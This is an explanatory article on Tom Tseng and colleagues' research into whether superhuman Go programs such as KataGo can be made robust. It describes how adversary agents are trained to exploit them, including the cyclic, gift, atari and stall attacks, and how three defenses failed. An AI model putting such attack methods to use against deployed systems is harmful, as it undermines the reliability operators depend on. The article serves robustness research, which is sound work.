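# Tom Tseng on whether superhuman Go AIs can be made adversarially robust

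## Tseng's question and how a superhuman Go program is beaten

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately looks for situations in which it fails. The board game Go has become a test case. Go programs have outplayed the best humans for about a decade. Yet researchers have trained weak opponents that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program of its time, by leading it into blunders that an amateur would avoid. In 2024, Tom Tseng and four co-authors investigated whether anyone can train such a program to stop making those blunders. They tried three defenses, and newly trained opponents beat all of them.

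Tseng is a research engineer at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. According to the institute's staff page, *Tom Tseng*, Tseng earlier worked as a software engineer at Gather and Cruise. Tseng co-authored *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the eleven-author paper that described the original attack on KataGo, and ran many of its evaluations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, covers the work on defenses. According to its statement of contributions, Tseng was the main technical contributor, wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments.

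### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture it and the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who then holds more of the board wins.

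Captures empty points that both sides can fill again, so positions could repeat forever. Most rule sets prevent this with a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position.

Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, which groups the opponent will be able to capture. Players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it whatever happens. A player who wrongly thinks a large group is alive can lose dozens of stones in one move, which usually loses the game.

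### How KataGo plays and learns

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The search starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favoring those that the policy rates highly or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit. With one visit per move, KataGo plays straight from its network, while with 4,096 visits it examines thousands of continuations before each move.

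The network learns by self-play, in which KataGo plays games against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search selected, and the value to predict who won. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and each improvement makes the next search stronger.

KataGo plays far beyond human level. Tseng and colleagues estimated that its official network of December 2023, using only 64 visits per move, has an Elo rating of 3,951, above the highest human rating of 3,877. By their figures, the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked is rated about 5,120 when it uses 4,096 visits. Under the Elo formula, a player rated more than 1,200 points lower would win less than one game in a thousand. These ratings are extrapolated from games between programs, which the researchers then tied to the human scale, but the gap is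 large enough that KataGo would still be above human level even if the estimates were considerably off.

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap and a large advantage in time. He received both because, as the Go school Go Magic notes in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), put the value of the handicap at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

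Even so, Shin lost the first game heavily. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Chinese news site 观察者网, drawing on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he kept to a plan of avoiding fights and holding territory in the deciding game. It also cited the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which considered the two wins significant because KataGo had until then dominated professionals who took the same handicap.

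Shin played sound, ordinary Go and protected a head start, so this was not an adversarial attack. The adversarial opponents that Wang and colleagues built need no head start, though they play ordinary Go badly.

### Training an opponent for a single victim

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with gray-box access. The attacker can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot see its weights or use them to compute which changes to a position would do the most damage. Someone running a copy of a commercial Go program at home has roughly this access. During the game, the attacker can only place stones or pass. The victim stays fixed, as a program does once its developers have released it.

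The adversary is a modified KataGo whose network has about one million parameters, compared with about 47 million for the 2022 victim. Its training differs from KataGo's in three ways.

The adversary trains by **victim-play** instead of self-play. It plays all its games against the frozen victim and learns only from positions where it is its own turn to move. If it also learned from the victim's moves, it would learn to imitate the victim instead of exploiting it.

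**The adversary's search predicts the victim's replies.** In self-play, it is reasonable for a program's search to model the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does, because the opponent is a copy. That model is wrong against a different player, so whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it draws the reply from the victim's network. Wang and colleagues mostly used a version that needs less compute because it predicts what the victim would play if it did not search. A more faithful version simulates the victim's whole search at each of these positions, but this multiplies the compute by the number of visits the victim uses.

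Wang and colleagues trained the adversary on a curriculum. Its network starts from random values, and a random player loses practically every game against KataGo, so it would have few wins to learn from. They therefore began with an early, weaker KataGo network as the opponent and moved to a later one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final network, they raised the victim's visits, eventually to 131,072 per move.

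The procedure first produced an adversary that won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early. Training took only 20.4 V100 GPU-days (one V100 GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day). Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones are enough to cancel the points for a large territory. KataGo passed while such stones were still on the board, the adversary passed in reply, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops the victim from passing while a pass could still change the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the victim with this rule.

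They then trained a new adversary against the patched victim. For a few hundred GPU-days it made little progress against victims that used search, then quite suddenly it found a strategy, the cyclic attack, that worked even against long searches.

### The trap on the board

The adversary first places a small group of stones and lets the victim build territory around it. The victim's stones gradually join into a closed ring with the small group inside. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and takes away its liberties.

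The victim can still easily save the ring at this stage by capturing the group inside it. That group has few liberties and cannot be defended, and capturing it opens up empty points next to the ring. Amateur players find this capture almost every time. KataGo instead evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring.

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning through these games. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, when no reply could help. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

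羊城晚报 remarked in its report on Shin's second game that when a Go program leaves an unsettled group alone, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. This is a good rule for a professional facing KataGo, and it helps explain why Shin avoided fights. But the rule fails in cyclic positions, where the program has no answer and leaves the ring alone because its evaluation is wrong.

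### What the 2023 attack achieved

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. The victim was the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the hand-written rule about passing.

| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are rough because each is based on only 50 games. With 36 wins in 50, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties in percent. A much more precise estimate would be hard to get, because at that setting KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps the victim, but Wang and colleagues concluded that it is not a practical defense.

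The adversary probably doesn't win simply by reading further ahead in the positions that matter. The victim searched far more than the adversary in three of the four settings, and giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help it and may have hurt it.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a loop as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues treat such a loop as the sign of a real exploit. An opponent that beat KataGo and everyone else would just be a better Go program. The loop was also surprising, because researchers had argued on theoretical grounds that such loops become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

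The weakness is not unique to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but winning at all is remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent.

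Humans transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of both papers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then applied the strategy without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, a public Go server, and won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the same idea against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The training had therefore found a general strategy that a person can understand and carry out, and that an attacker can learn on an open program and then use on a closed one.

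### Three definitions of robustness

KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. Judging whether this succeeded requires a definition of robustness. In image recognition, researchers often call a classifier robust if no tiny change to the pixels alters its answer. Go has no equally obvious standard, and every program must have some weakness because perfect play is out of reach. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three definitions, which they believe also apply to AI systems outside Go.

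**Human robustness** concerns blunders that a person would not make. Imagine an observer who knows everything about the game, including how it will end if nobody intervenes. The observer may stop play at any point and ask a human of ordinary skill to make some of the program's moves, without advice or knowledge of what comes later. The program is not human-robust if there is a point where the human would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the program. In Go, doing substantially better means winning a game that the program would lose.

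The observer chooses when the human steps in. Without an observer, the human would have to foresee the program's failures or outplay it for the whole game, and nobody can do the latter against KataGo. Letting the human look back over the finished game would give them more information than an ordinary player has. The observer's choice is a compromise, but it still gives a hint, since a player called to the board at move 200 may guess that something is wrong there.

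The other conditions make the test fairer. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, a beginner might spoil an attack by accident while hurrying to capture stones that were already lost. The definition also applies only relative to a given set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, because one could invent an opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human at the board. KataGo fails even a lenient version of the test against the cyclic attack, because an amateur called in at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring.

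A program's **training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate. If the program uses a fixed amount of computation, *I*, for each move, the adversary can use no more than *I* per move, which excludes adversaries that win only by searching longer. For *p*-level robustness, the adversary has to win at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games, so it needs to win half of them at the 50% level and 97% at the 3% level.

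Nobody can try every possible way of training an adversary, so experiments can only give an upper bound on robustness. One upper bound requires no experiment. A program wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, so repeating the victim's own training always produces an adversary that wins 50% of the time. Robustness at the 50% level therefore cannot exceed the amount of training used to produce the victim. If the attacker can read the victim's weights, it drops to zero, because copying them requires no training. This is one reason the definition is informative only for attackers with more limited access.

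The original cyclic attack shows that the compute needed to beat a victim can be far below the free bound. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo network took 21,681 V100 GPU-days to train, which is the free bound at the 50% level. The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 10% as much, and won 97% of games against a victim using 4,096 visits while using only 600 itself. So 2,223 GPU-days is an upper bound even at the 3% level, where the adversary must win 97% of games instead of half. Wang and colleagues had reported 14% instead of 10% for the same adversary because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.

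**Inference-compute robustness** concerns whether a program can correct its own mistakes when it has more time. Tseng and colleagues define it as the rate at which the program's win rate against an adversary rises as it uses more computation per move. For a set of adversaries, they use the slowest rate of improvement against any of them. They call this definition more speculative than the other two, and they suggest comparing the rate with how quickly extra search improves the program's results against a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. If the program improves much more slowly against an adversary, it has a weakness that more search does not easily fix. In the 2023 experiments, increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, a factor of about 2,400, raised its win rate against the cyclic adversary from about 3% to 28%.

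## Training KataGo on the attacks

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer, began training the program on examples of the cyclic attack, a method called adversarial training. He started 0.08% of self-play games, about one in 1,250, from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way, rather than having KataGo play the adversary itself. Players on Go servers later found other versions of the attack, and Wu added these, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

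Training on seeded games stops the old attack because they supply examples that ordinary self-play rarely produces. KataGo plays both sides of each game to the end. The ring is either captured or saved, and training moves the network's estimates for the earlier positions toward that result. In some of these games, the search also finds the capture that saves the ring, and the policy learns to propose it.

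By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary without search in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a results page on the researchers' website. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the defended network. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of 400 games against a victim using 4,096 visits per move and 7 of 40 games against one using 100,000. The attack was still cyclic, but the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

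The May 2023 network had only five months of adversarial training, so more might have closed the gap. Tseng and colleagues therefore attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had about 3.3 times as much, and later a network from May 2024, which had about 4.7 times as much.

### The gift attack

To encourage a new kind of attack, they started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it learned the cyclic strategy. After training against the December 2023 network, this **gift adversary** won 91% of games against it at 512 visits. Its training took about 6% as much compute as that network's.

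The attack exploits the positional superko rule used in these games, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. An eye is an empty point that a group completely surrounds, and a group with two eyes is alive because the opponent can never fill both. The adversary first leaves a group in the victim's territory that has one eye and should die, with a single victim stone next to it. The victim needlessly adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. The victim now needs to recapture that stone to prevent a second eye, but superko forbids it because the board would return to its position before the victim added the second stone. The adversary then completes the second eye, and its group lives.

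The gift would not help the victim even without a superko rule. KataGo also trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. That input is of limited use here because the recapture becomes illegal only after the victim has given the stones away.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the same website, follows one such game. The victim's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. The victim first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and did so repeatedly afterward. At move 344 the gift revived an entire group. The victim still appeared to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost its lead.

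The adversary's win rate falls steeply once the victim uses more than 1,024 visits. The damage comes only a few moves after the gift, so a longer search finds it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come long before the capture.

The gift adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But when Wu examined older networks, they also misjudged the positions that the adversary had produced, so the weakness was probably not new. The adversary had probably specialized in leading one particular network into those positions.

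### New cyclic attacks

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary by fine-tuning the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. Over several months, they kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network, so they called it the **continuous adversary**. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied its shapes. The researchers suspect that Wu's training left fewer versions of the attack that worked.

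In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. This defended against both attacks. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary from May 2023 again, this time against the May 2024 network. This produced the **big adversary**, which gets the victim to build a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The researchers stopped the training while its win rate was still rising, because games against victims with long searches had come to require a lot of compute.

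The compute this attack needs depends on whether the attacker starts from scratch or from an existing adversary. Training the big adversary and the earlier adversaries it was built from took 3,671 V100 GPU-days, about 9% of the 41,511 used to train its victim, the May 2024 network. The final fine-tuning alone took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of the victim's training compute. The 9% figure is the relevant one for training-compute robustness, which counts all the compute used to produce an adversary. The 0.7% figure is closer to what an attacker needs to adapt an existing adversary after the developer has released a defended network.

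Amateurs find the new cyclic attacks no harder to stop than the original, and they can avoid the gift attack by not giving stones away. The defended networks therefore also fail the test of human robustness.

### Winning by hand

Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo by hand with the original attack, also tried to copy the three new ones against the December 2023 network. He eventually won with each, but at very different levels of search.

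Pelrine beat the victim network with the gift attack when the network used one visit per move. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Setting up the shapes was easy, but the victim no longer offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues think the attacker has to balance the whole board, because the victim will play any valuable moves available elsewhere, but if there are none, its search concentrates on the area of the gift and finds the danger. The adversary can probably strike this balance more precisely than a person, although it too fails when the victim searches long enough.

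The continuous adversary's attack was the hardest to copy and took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. In the successful attempt, Pelrine combined the threat to the ring with one to cut off and capture a long tail of stones attached to it. The move looked natural even for a player who wasn't trying to capture the ring, which may have made the victim less likely to examine what would happen to the ring next. KataGo also made the critical mistake in that position at 4,096 visits.

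The big adversary's attack was much easier to learn. Pelrine won on the third attempt, against a victim using 4,096 visits. The main difficulty was making the group inside the ring large without letting the victim invade it. These wins show that a person can exploit a defended KataGo without access to the network during the game. Each was a single win after earlier failures, so they can't be used to estimate a human win rate.

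### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Each time Wu's training blocked the known attacks, a new one followed. Tseng and colleagues repeated this process themselves, aiming to continue until no effective attacks were left, and called the procedure **iterated adversarial training**. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained against the latest adversary until its win rate leveled off. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

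During its part of a round, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength. In the adversarial games it learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10% of its new training data. In preliminary experiments, a share of at least 20% often made the network considerably weaker, while a share of 5% or less slowed its progress against the attack.

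This is far more than KataGo's official training contains. The method also doesn't require an expert to write positions, though KataGo needs more games to learn the same thing.

With 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, even though that adversary plays ordinary Go badly. The final victim, v9, beat all the earlier adversaries. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which was unplanned but probably helped.

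They then trained one more adversary, a9, against v9. a9 won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every adversary used a ring, but the details changed from round to round. One built a very large group inside the ring, and others added kos, where the two players can take turns capturing single stones. a9 used a small diamond of four stones. A human who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all.

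The attack also worked on a network trained the other way. Without further training, a9 won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The continuous adversary transferred poorly to v9, winning only 5% of games.

The defense made v9 somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, its estimated Elo rating is 5,017, 107 points below that of the 2022 network it came from. With equal search, the older network won 66% of games between them. The loss matters to users who want the best possible moves, but v9 is still far above human level.

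### Attacks from outside the series

The adversary a9 had trained against every intermediate victim, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries using only v9 as the victim.

They started the **atari adversary** from the same early, non-cyclic version as the gift adversary, but it still arrived at a cyclic attack. It leads the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These shapes are usually strong, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect through the other point. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split the joints. *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these games, shows the victim connecting each time, which uses up the ring's liberties until the adversary captures everything. The victim could have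 saved itself by capturing one of the many adversary stones in atari.

The atari adversary, trained with about 5% as much compute as v9, won 81% of games against v9 at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The **stall adversary**, which the researchers fine-tuned from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It is named for passing on its first few moves. A victim playing White could win immediately by passing in reply, because White receives points for moving second, but a default KataGo setting prevents this.

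The drop between 512 and 4,096 visits shows that v9 can correct these mistakes by searching longer, but a9 still wins most games at 4,096 visits. The atari adversary used 600 visits itself when it played v9 at 512 visits. Its wins did not depend entirely on that search, because it still won 13% of games against v9 at 512 visits when it played with no search.

The atari adversary's progress had stalled by the end of its training run, but the original cyclic adversary had also seemed stuck before its sudden breakthrough. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether a longer run would have produced a similar jump. The iterated defense did make KataGo harder to attack at high visit counts. Neither of the two new adversaries became effective at those counts, whereas the original adversary had done so against the undefended network.

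### Why defense was cheap and attack expensive

Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An adversary has to find a new weakness, whereas a victim only has to learn to counter an existing strategy. Adversary training also usually starts against a victim with very little search and then increases the search in steps, each of which makes the training games slower.

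These figures favor the defender less than they seem to, because a developer who wants to train against new attacks has to find them first and so needs the compute for both sides. The attacker needs only one attack that works. The compute required also weakened the defense. From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries never trained against victims using more than 64 visits, and several remained poor at beating victims that searched, which left the next victim with only a weak attack to learn from.

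Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program robust, because defending against each known attack takes little compute. They therefore want methods that find attacks with less compute, and suggest two. **Relaxed adversarial training** lets the attacker describe a situation in which the system would fail, without constructing the complete input. In Go, the attacker might then not have to find all the moves that lead to a trap. **Latent adversarial training** changes the numbers inside the network directly, instead of searching for board positions that would have the same effect. They did not test either method on KataGo.

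### How much extra search helps

The table below shows the main results. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column shows the adversary's total training compute as a share of the victim's. For v9, the victim's total includes compute spent on the adversaries it trained against.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
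| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 network | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| v9 | a9 | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| v9 | a9 | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| v9 | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| v9 | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| v9 | Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
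| v9 | Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

More search helps the victim in every case. But Tseng and colleagues found that the victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves, so none of the defended networks has strong inference-compute robustness. The networks did much better against the gift and atari adversaries.

Doubling the search four times, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, improved v9's results against a9 by the equivalent of roughly 120 Elo points, and the May 2024 network's results against the big adversary by roughly 150. According to KataGo's training website, a single doubling of speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points in games between its networks. That estimate comes from games with several hundred visits per move, and extra search usually helps less at higher counts, so the gap between ordinary games and these adversarial ones is probably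 smaller than the numbers suggest. Against the atari adversary, v9 gained about 800 points from three doublings, between 512 and 4,096 visits.

### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their modified software could not yet run them. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of any newer KataGo network, so it is unknown how well the program now resists these attacks.

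The Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be clueless, but the report of his remark, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026), names no program except AlphaGo and describes no test games.

In August 2026, KataGo's developers added the first transformer networks to the official training run and began switching self-play to them. These networks differ in basic design from all the KataGo networks that the adversaries beat.

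## Replacing the network and finding the cause of the weakness

Both forms of adversarial training changed the games KataGo learned from but kept the same type of network. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a different type. Tseng and colleagues had reason to suspect that convolutional networks contributed to the weakness, because the other programs vulnerable to the cyclic attack also use them or, where their code is closed, probably do.

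### A rule that fails on rings

A convolutional layer updates its description of each point on the board using only the points around it. Information moves a short distance per layer, so stones on one side of a large group can affect how the network evaluates the other side only after many layers.

David Wu suggested that KataGo had therefore learned a local rule for judging whether a group is alive. The network might count liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties next to it. This works if the group is shaped like a line or a tree, but on a ring the totals can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a ring that is nearly captured looks safe. A correct rule is harder to learn because it has to account for which liberties have already been counted. Large rings in danger are also so rare in ordinary games that the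 simpler rule almost never fails.

Wu noticed that editing the position to break the ring usually removes KataGo's error, even if the group inside remains surrounded. This supports the idea that the ring itself causes the error. But Wu inferred the counting rule from KataGo's behavior and did not find it inside the network.

A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and in every layer it can pass information directly between any two patches. If the weakness comes from working only with neighboring points, a transformer should not have it.

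### A Go program built on a transformer

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and search, and replaced the main body of the network. They began with 4 layers because a small network generates games quickly, then moved to 8 and then 16. Each larger network first trained on its predecessor's games and then generated its own.

These transformers generated all the training games. Earlier Go transformers had learned from games by humans or convolutional programs, and could have picked up the weakness by imitation. The researchers also trained a convolutional control network from scratch with similar settings. It ended up about as strong as the 8-layer transformer with a fifth as many parameters, so transformers of this kind seem less suited to Go.

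Training the transformer took 563 V100 GPU-days, under 3% of the GPU-days estimated for the 2022 KataGo network. The resulting program is strong but depends heavily on search. Its estimated Elo rating at 32,768 visits is 3,863, just below the highest human rating. At 65,536 visits, its estimated rating is 3,974, about 100 points above the highest human rating. KataGo's December 2023 network reaches a similar level with 64 visits.

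The researchers also tested the transformer against people, using a version with 65,536 visits and 64 parallel search threads. Parallel search is faster but slightly weaker, and they estimated this version's rating at 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and peaked at ninth place, although strong professionals rarely play there.

It then won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, the researchers' page of annotated games, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, won the first of two faster games after the program misplayed the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch and lost by 4 points.

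Three games, one of them played under a restriction, cannot show that the program is superhuman, but they are consistent with the estimate that it plays at a strong professional level. The loss came in an opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed. The two types of network therefore shared a second weakness, which KataGo's developers corrected by adding positions from that opening to its training games. The transformer's training did not include those positions.

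### The ring still works

The original cyclic adversary had never trained against a transformer, and it won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. That is close to its results against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against versions using up to 2,048 visits.

The fine-tuned adversary tends to fill the board and build its ring near the center. In one game on the *Vision transformer* page, it claimed the center at move 17, and the victim completed the ring around it at move 248. The victim captured the group inside at move 255, but the adversary formed another group in the empty space and captured the ring at move 335.

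Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, playing the same 64-thread version the professionals had faced. This was the easiest of the attacks Pelrine copied by hand. Pelrine gave the groups surrounding the ring many liberties, so the victim would have had to detect the danger early to save itself.

A small constructed position on an 11×11 board isolates the error. Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. With the ring intact, the transformer needed more search to favor Black, and at 2,048 visits it gave White 6.5%.

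The weakness also appeared early in the transformer's training, and stronger versions generally lost more often to the original adversary. Each time the researchers switched to a larger, randomly initialized network, the vulnerability fell, then quickly returned as that network learned from the earlier games. Longer training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to remove the weakness.

The convolutional control followed the same pattern. The adversary fine-tuned against the transformer also beat the control, so that attack does not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. However, the control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. Transformers may therefore be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal skill, but the difference is far too small to serve as a defense.

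Fine-tuning the adversary for this attack took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer. Including the original adversary's training, the total was 2,632 GPU-days, or 467%. The 409 and 563 figures are idealized. The actual runs took 711 and 1,247 GPU-days because an inefficient precision setting slowed them.

The percentage is high mainly because the victim had so little training. The big adversary took more compute in total, but its victim had far more training. Still, 2,632 GPU-days is well above the free bound of 563, the compute needed to repeat the transformer's own training, so the experiment does not show that the transformer has low training-compute robustness. But the transformer did fail the test of human robustness, since an amateur would have saved the ring.

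### Mixing the two designs

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may do better. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a group in Taiwan that does not include David Wu, alternated the two kinds of layer so that the network could process both local shapes and the whole board. The group compared this hybrid with a purely convolutional network, using ten blocks (small stacks of layers) in each. Both networks learned from one million games between strong amateurs, with no self-play. The hybrid won 56.7% of its games against the convolutional network.

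They then tested both networks on 24 positions that already contained a ring, taken from the original adversary's published games. Each network, using search, played 30 games against that adversary from each position. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The hybrid did better from every position, though the share of games it lost ranged from none to half depending on the position.

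Wu and colleagues also had the networks predict which player would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. In the ring positions, the mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with the hybrid. Predicting 0 (undecided) for every point would give an error of about 1, so without search the hybrid was still no better than that on average. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, the published version of the work, repeats these results and reports that the hybrid also played better in 9×9 Go and the board game Hex.

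The 23.91% is not directly comparable with the 78% that the fine-tuned adversary achieved against the pure transformer. Starting from a finished ring tests whether a network can escape the trap, but not whether an opponent can lead it there. More importantly, the adversary had trained against KataGo and could not adapt to the hybrid. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against the unadapted adversary, which won only 2.5% of games. Wu and colleagues left designing new attacks on their network to future work.

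It is also unknown how KataGo's own transformer networks, introduced in 2026, would do against a cyclic attack. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the strongest of them, reports in *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often with the same amount of search, but that finding is about ordinary games. The result for Tseng's transformer is a poor guide, because that network was much weaker and was not trained on ring positions.

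### What could cause the weakness instead

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that makes the same errors. If it misjudges a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack the ring, and few games end in a way that would correct the error. Training can then settle into a state where the program plays well against itself but badly against a player who tries something else.

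One failed experiment fits this account. The researchers started an adversary from the 2022 KataGo network instead of from random values, and it made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had clearly improved. An adversary that starts with KataGo's judgments may struggle to find where they are wrong, although a longer run might have succeeded.

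Self-play also falls short of perfect play in much simpler games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained programs by self-play on Connect Four and Chomp, where a computer can work out the best moves exactly. The programs became strong but could not play optimally throughout a game. Adding the correct moves as training targets helped considerably and produced perfect full games on one Chomp board. This suggests that self-play had not supplied the necessary information, but playing imperfectly is a much milder failure than losing a won game to an amateur's trick.

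Self-play is probably not necessary for the weakness, because the convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment had learned only from human games and still lost 70% of its games from ring positions. A simpler explanation for both cases is that dangerous large rings are rare in both human and self-play training games. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the attack after training on many rings.

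Making the networks slightly deeper seems unlikely to help, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would. Even a transformer that can connect distant points may need several steps to follow a group all the way round, and 16 layers might be too few. The researchers argue that if this were the cause, the problem should ease on small boards, where there is less to follow. But their transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards and misjudged the 11×11 position. The 2022 KataGo network had 40 blocks and was vulnerable too.

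The limits of search explain why the mistake goes uncorrected, but not what causes it. A cyclic attacker can put almost any number of moves between the decisive mistake and the capture, for example by giving the surrounding groups more liberties, as Pelrine did. In the gift attack, this delay is short and fixed. The number of possible continuations grows very quickly with each further move, so even with many more visits, the search looks only slightly further ahead. The search is also less likely to examine the moves that would save the ring when the network rates the ring as safe.

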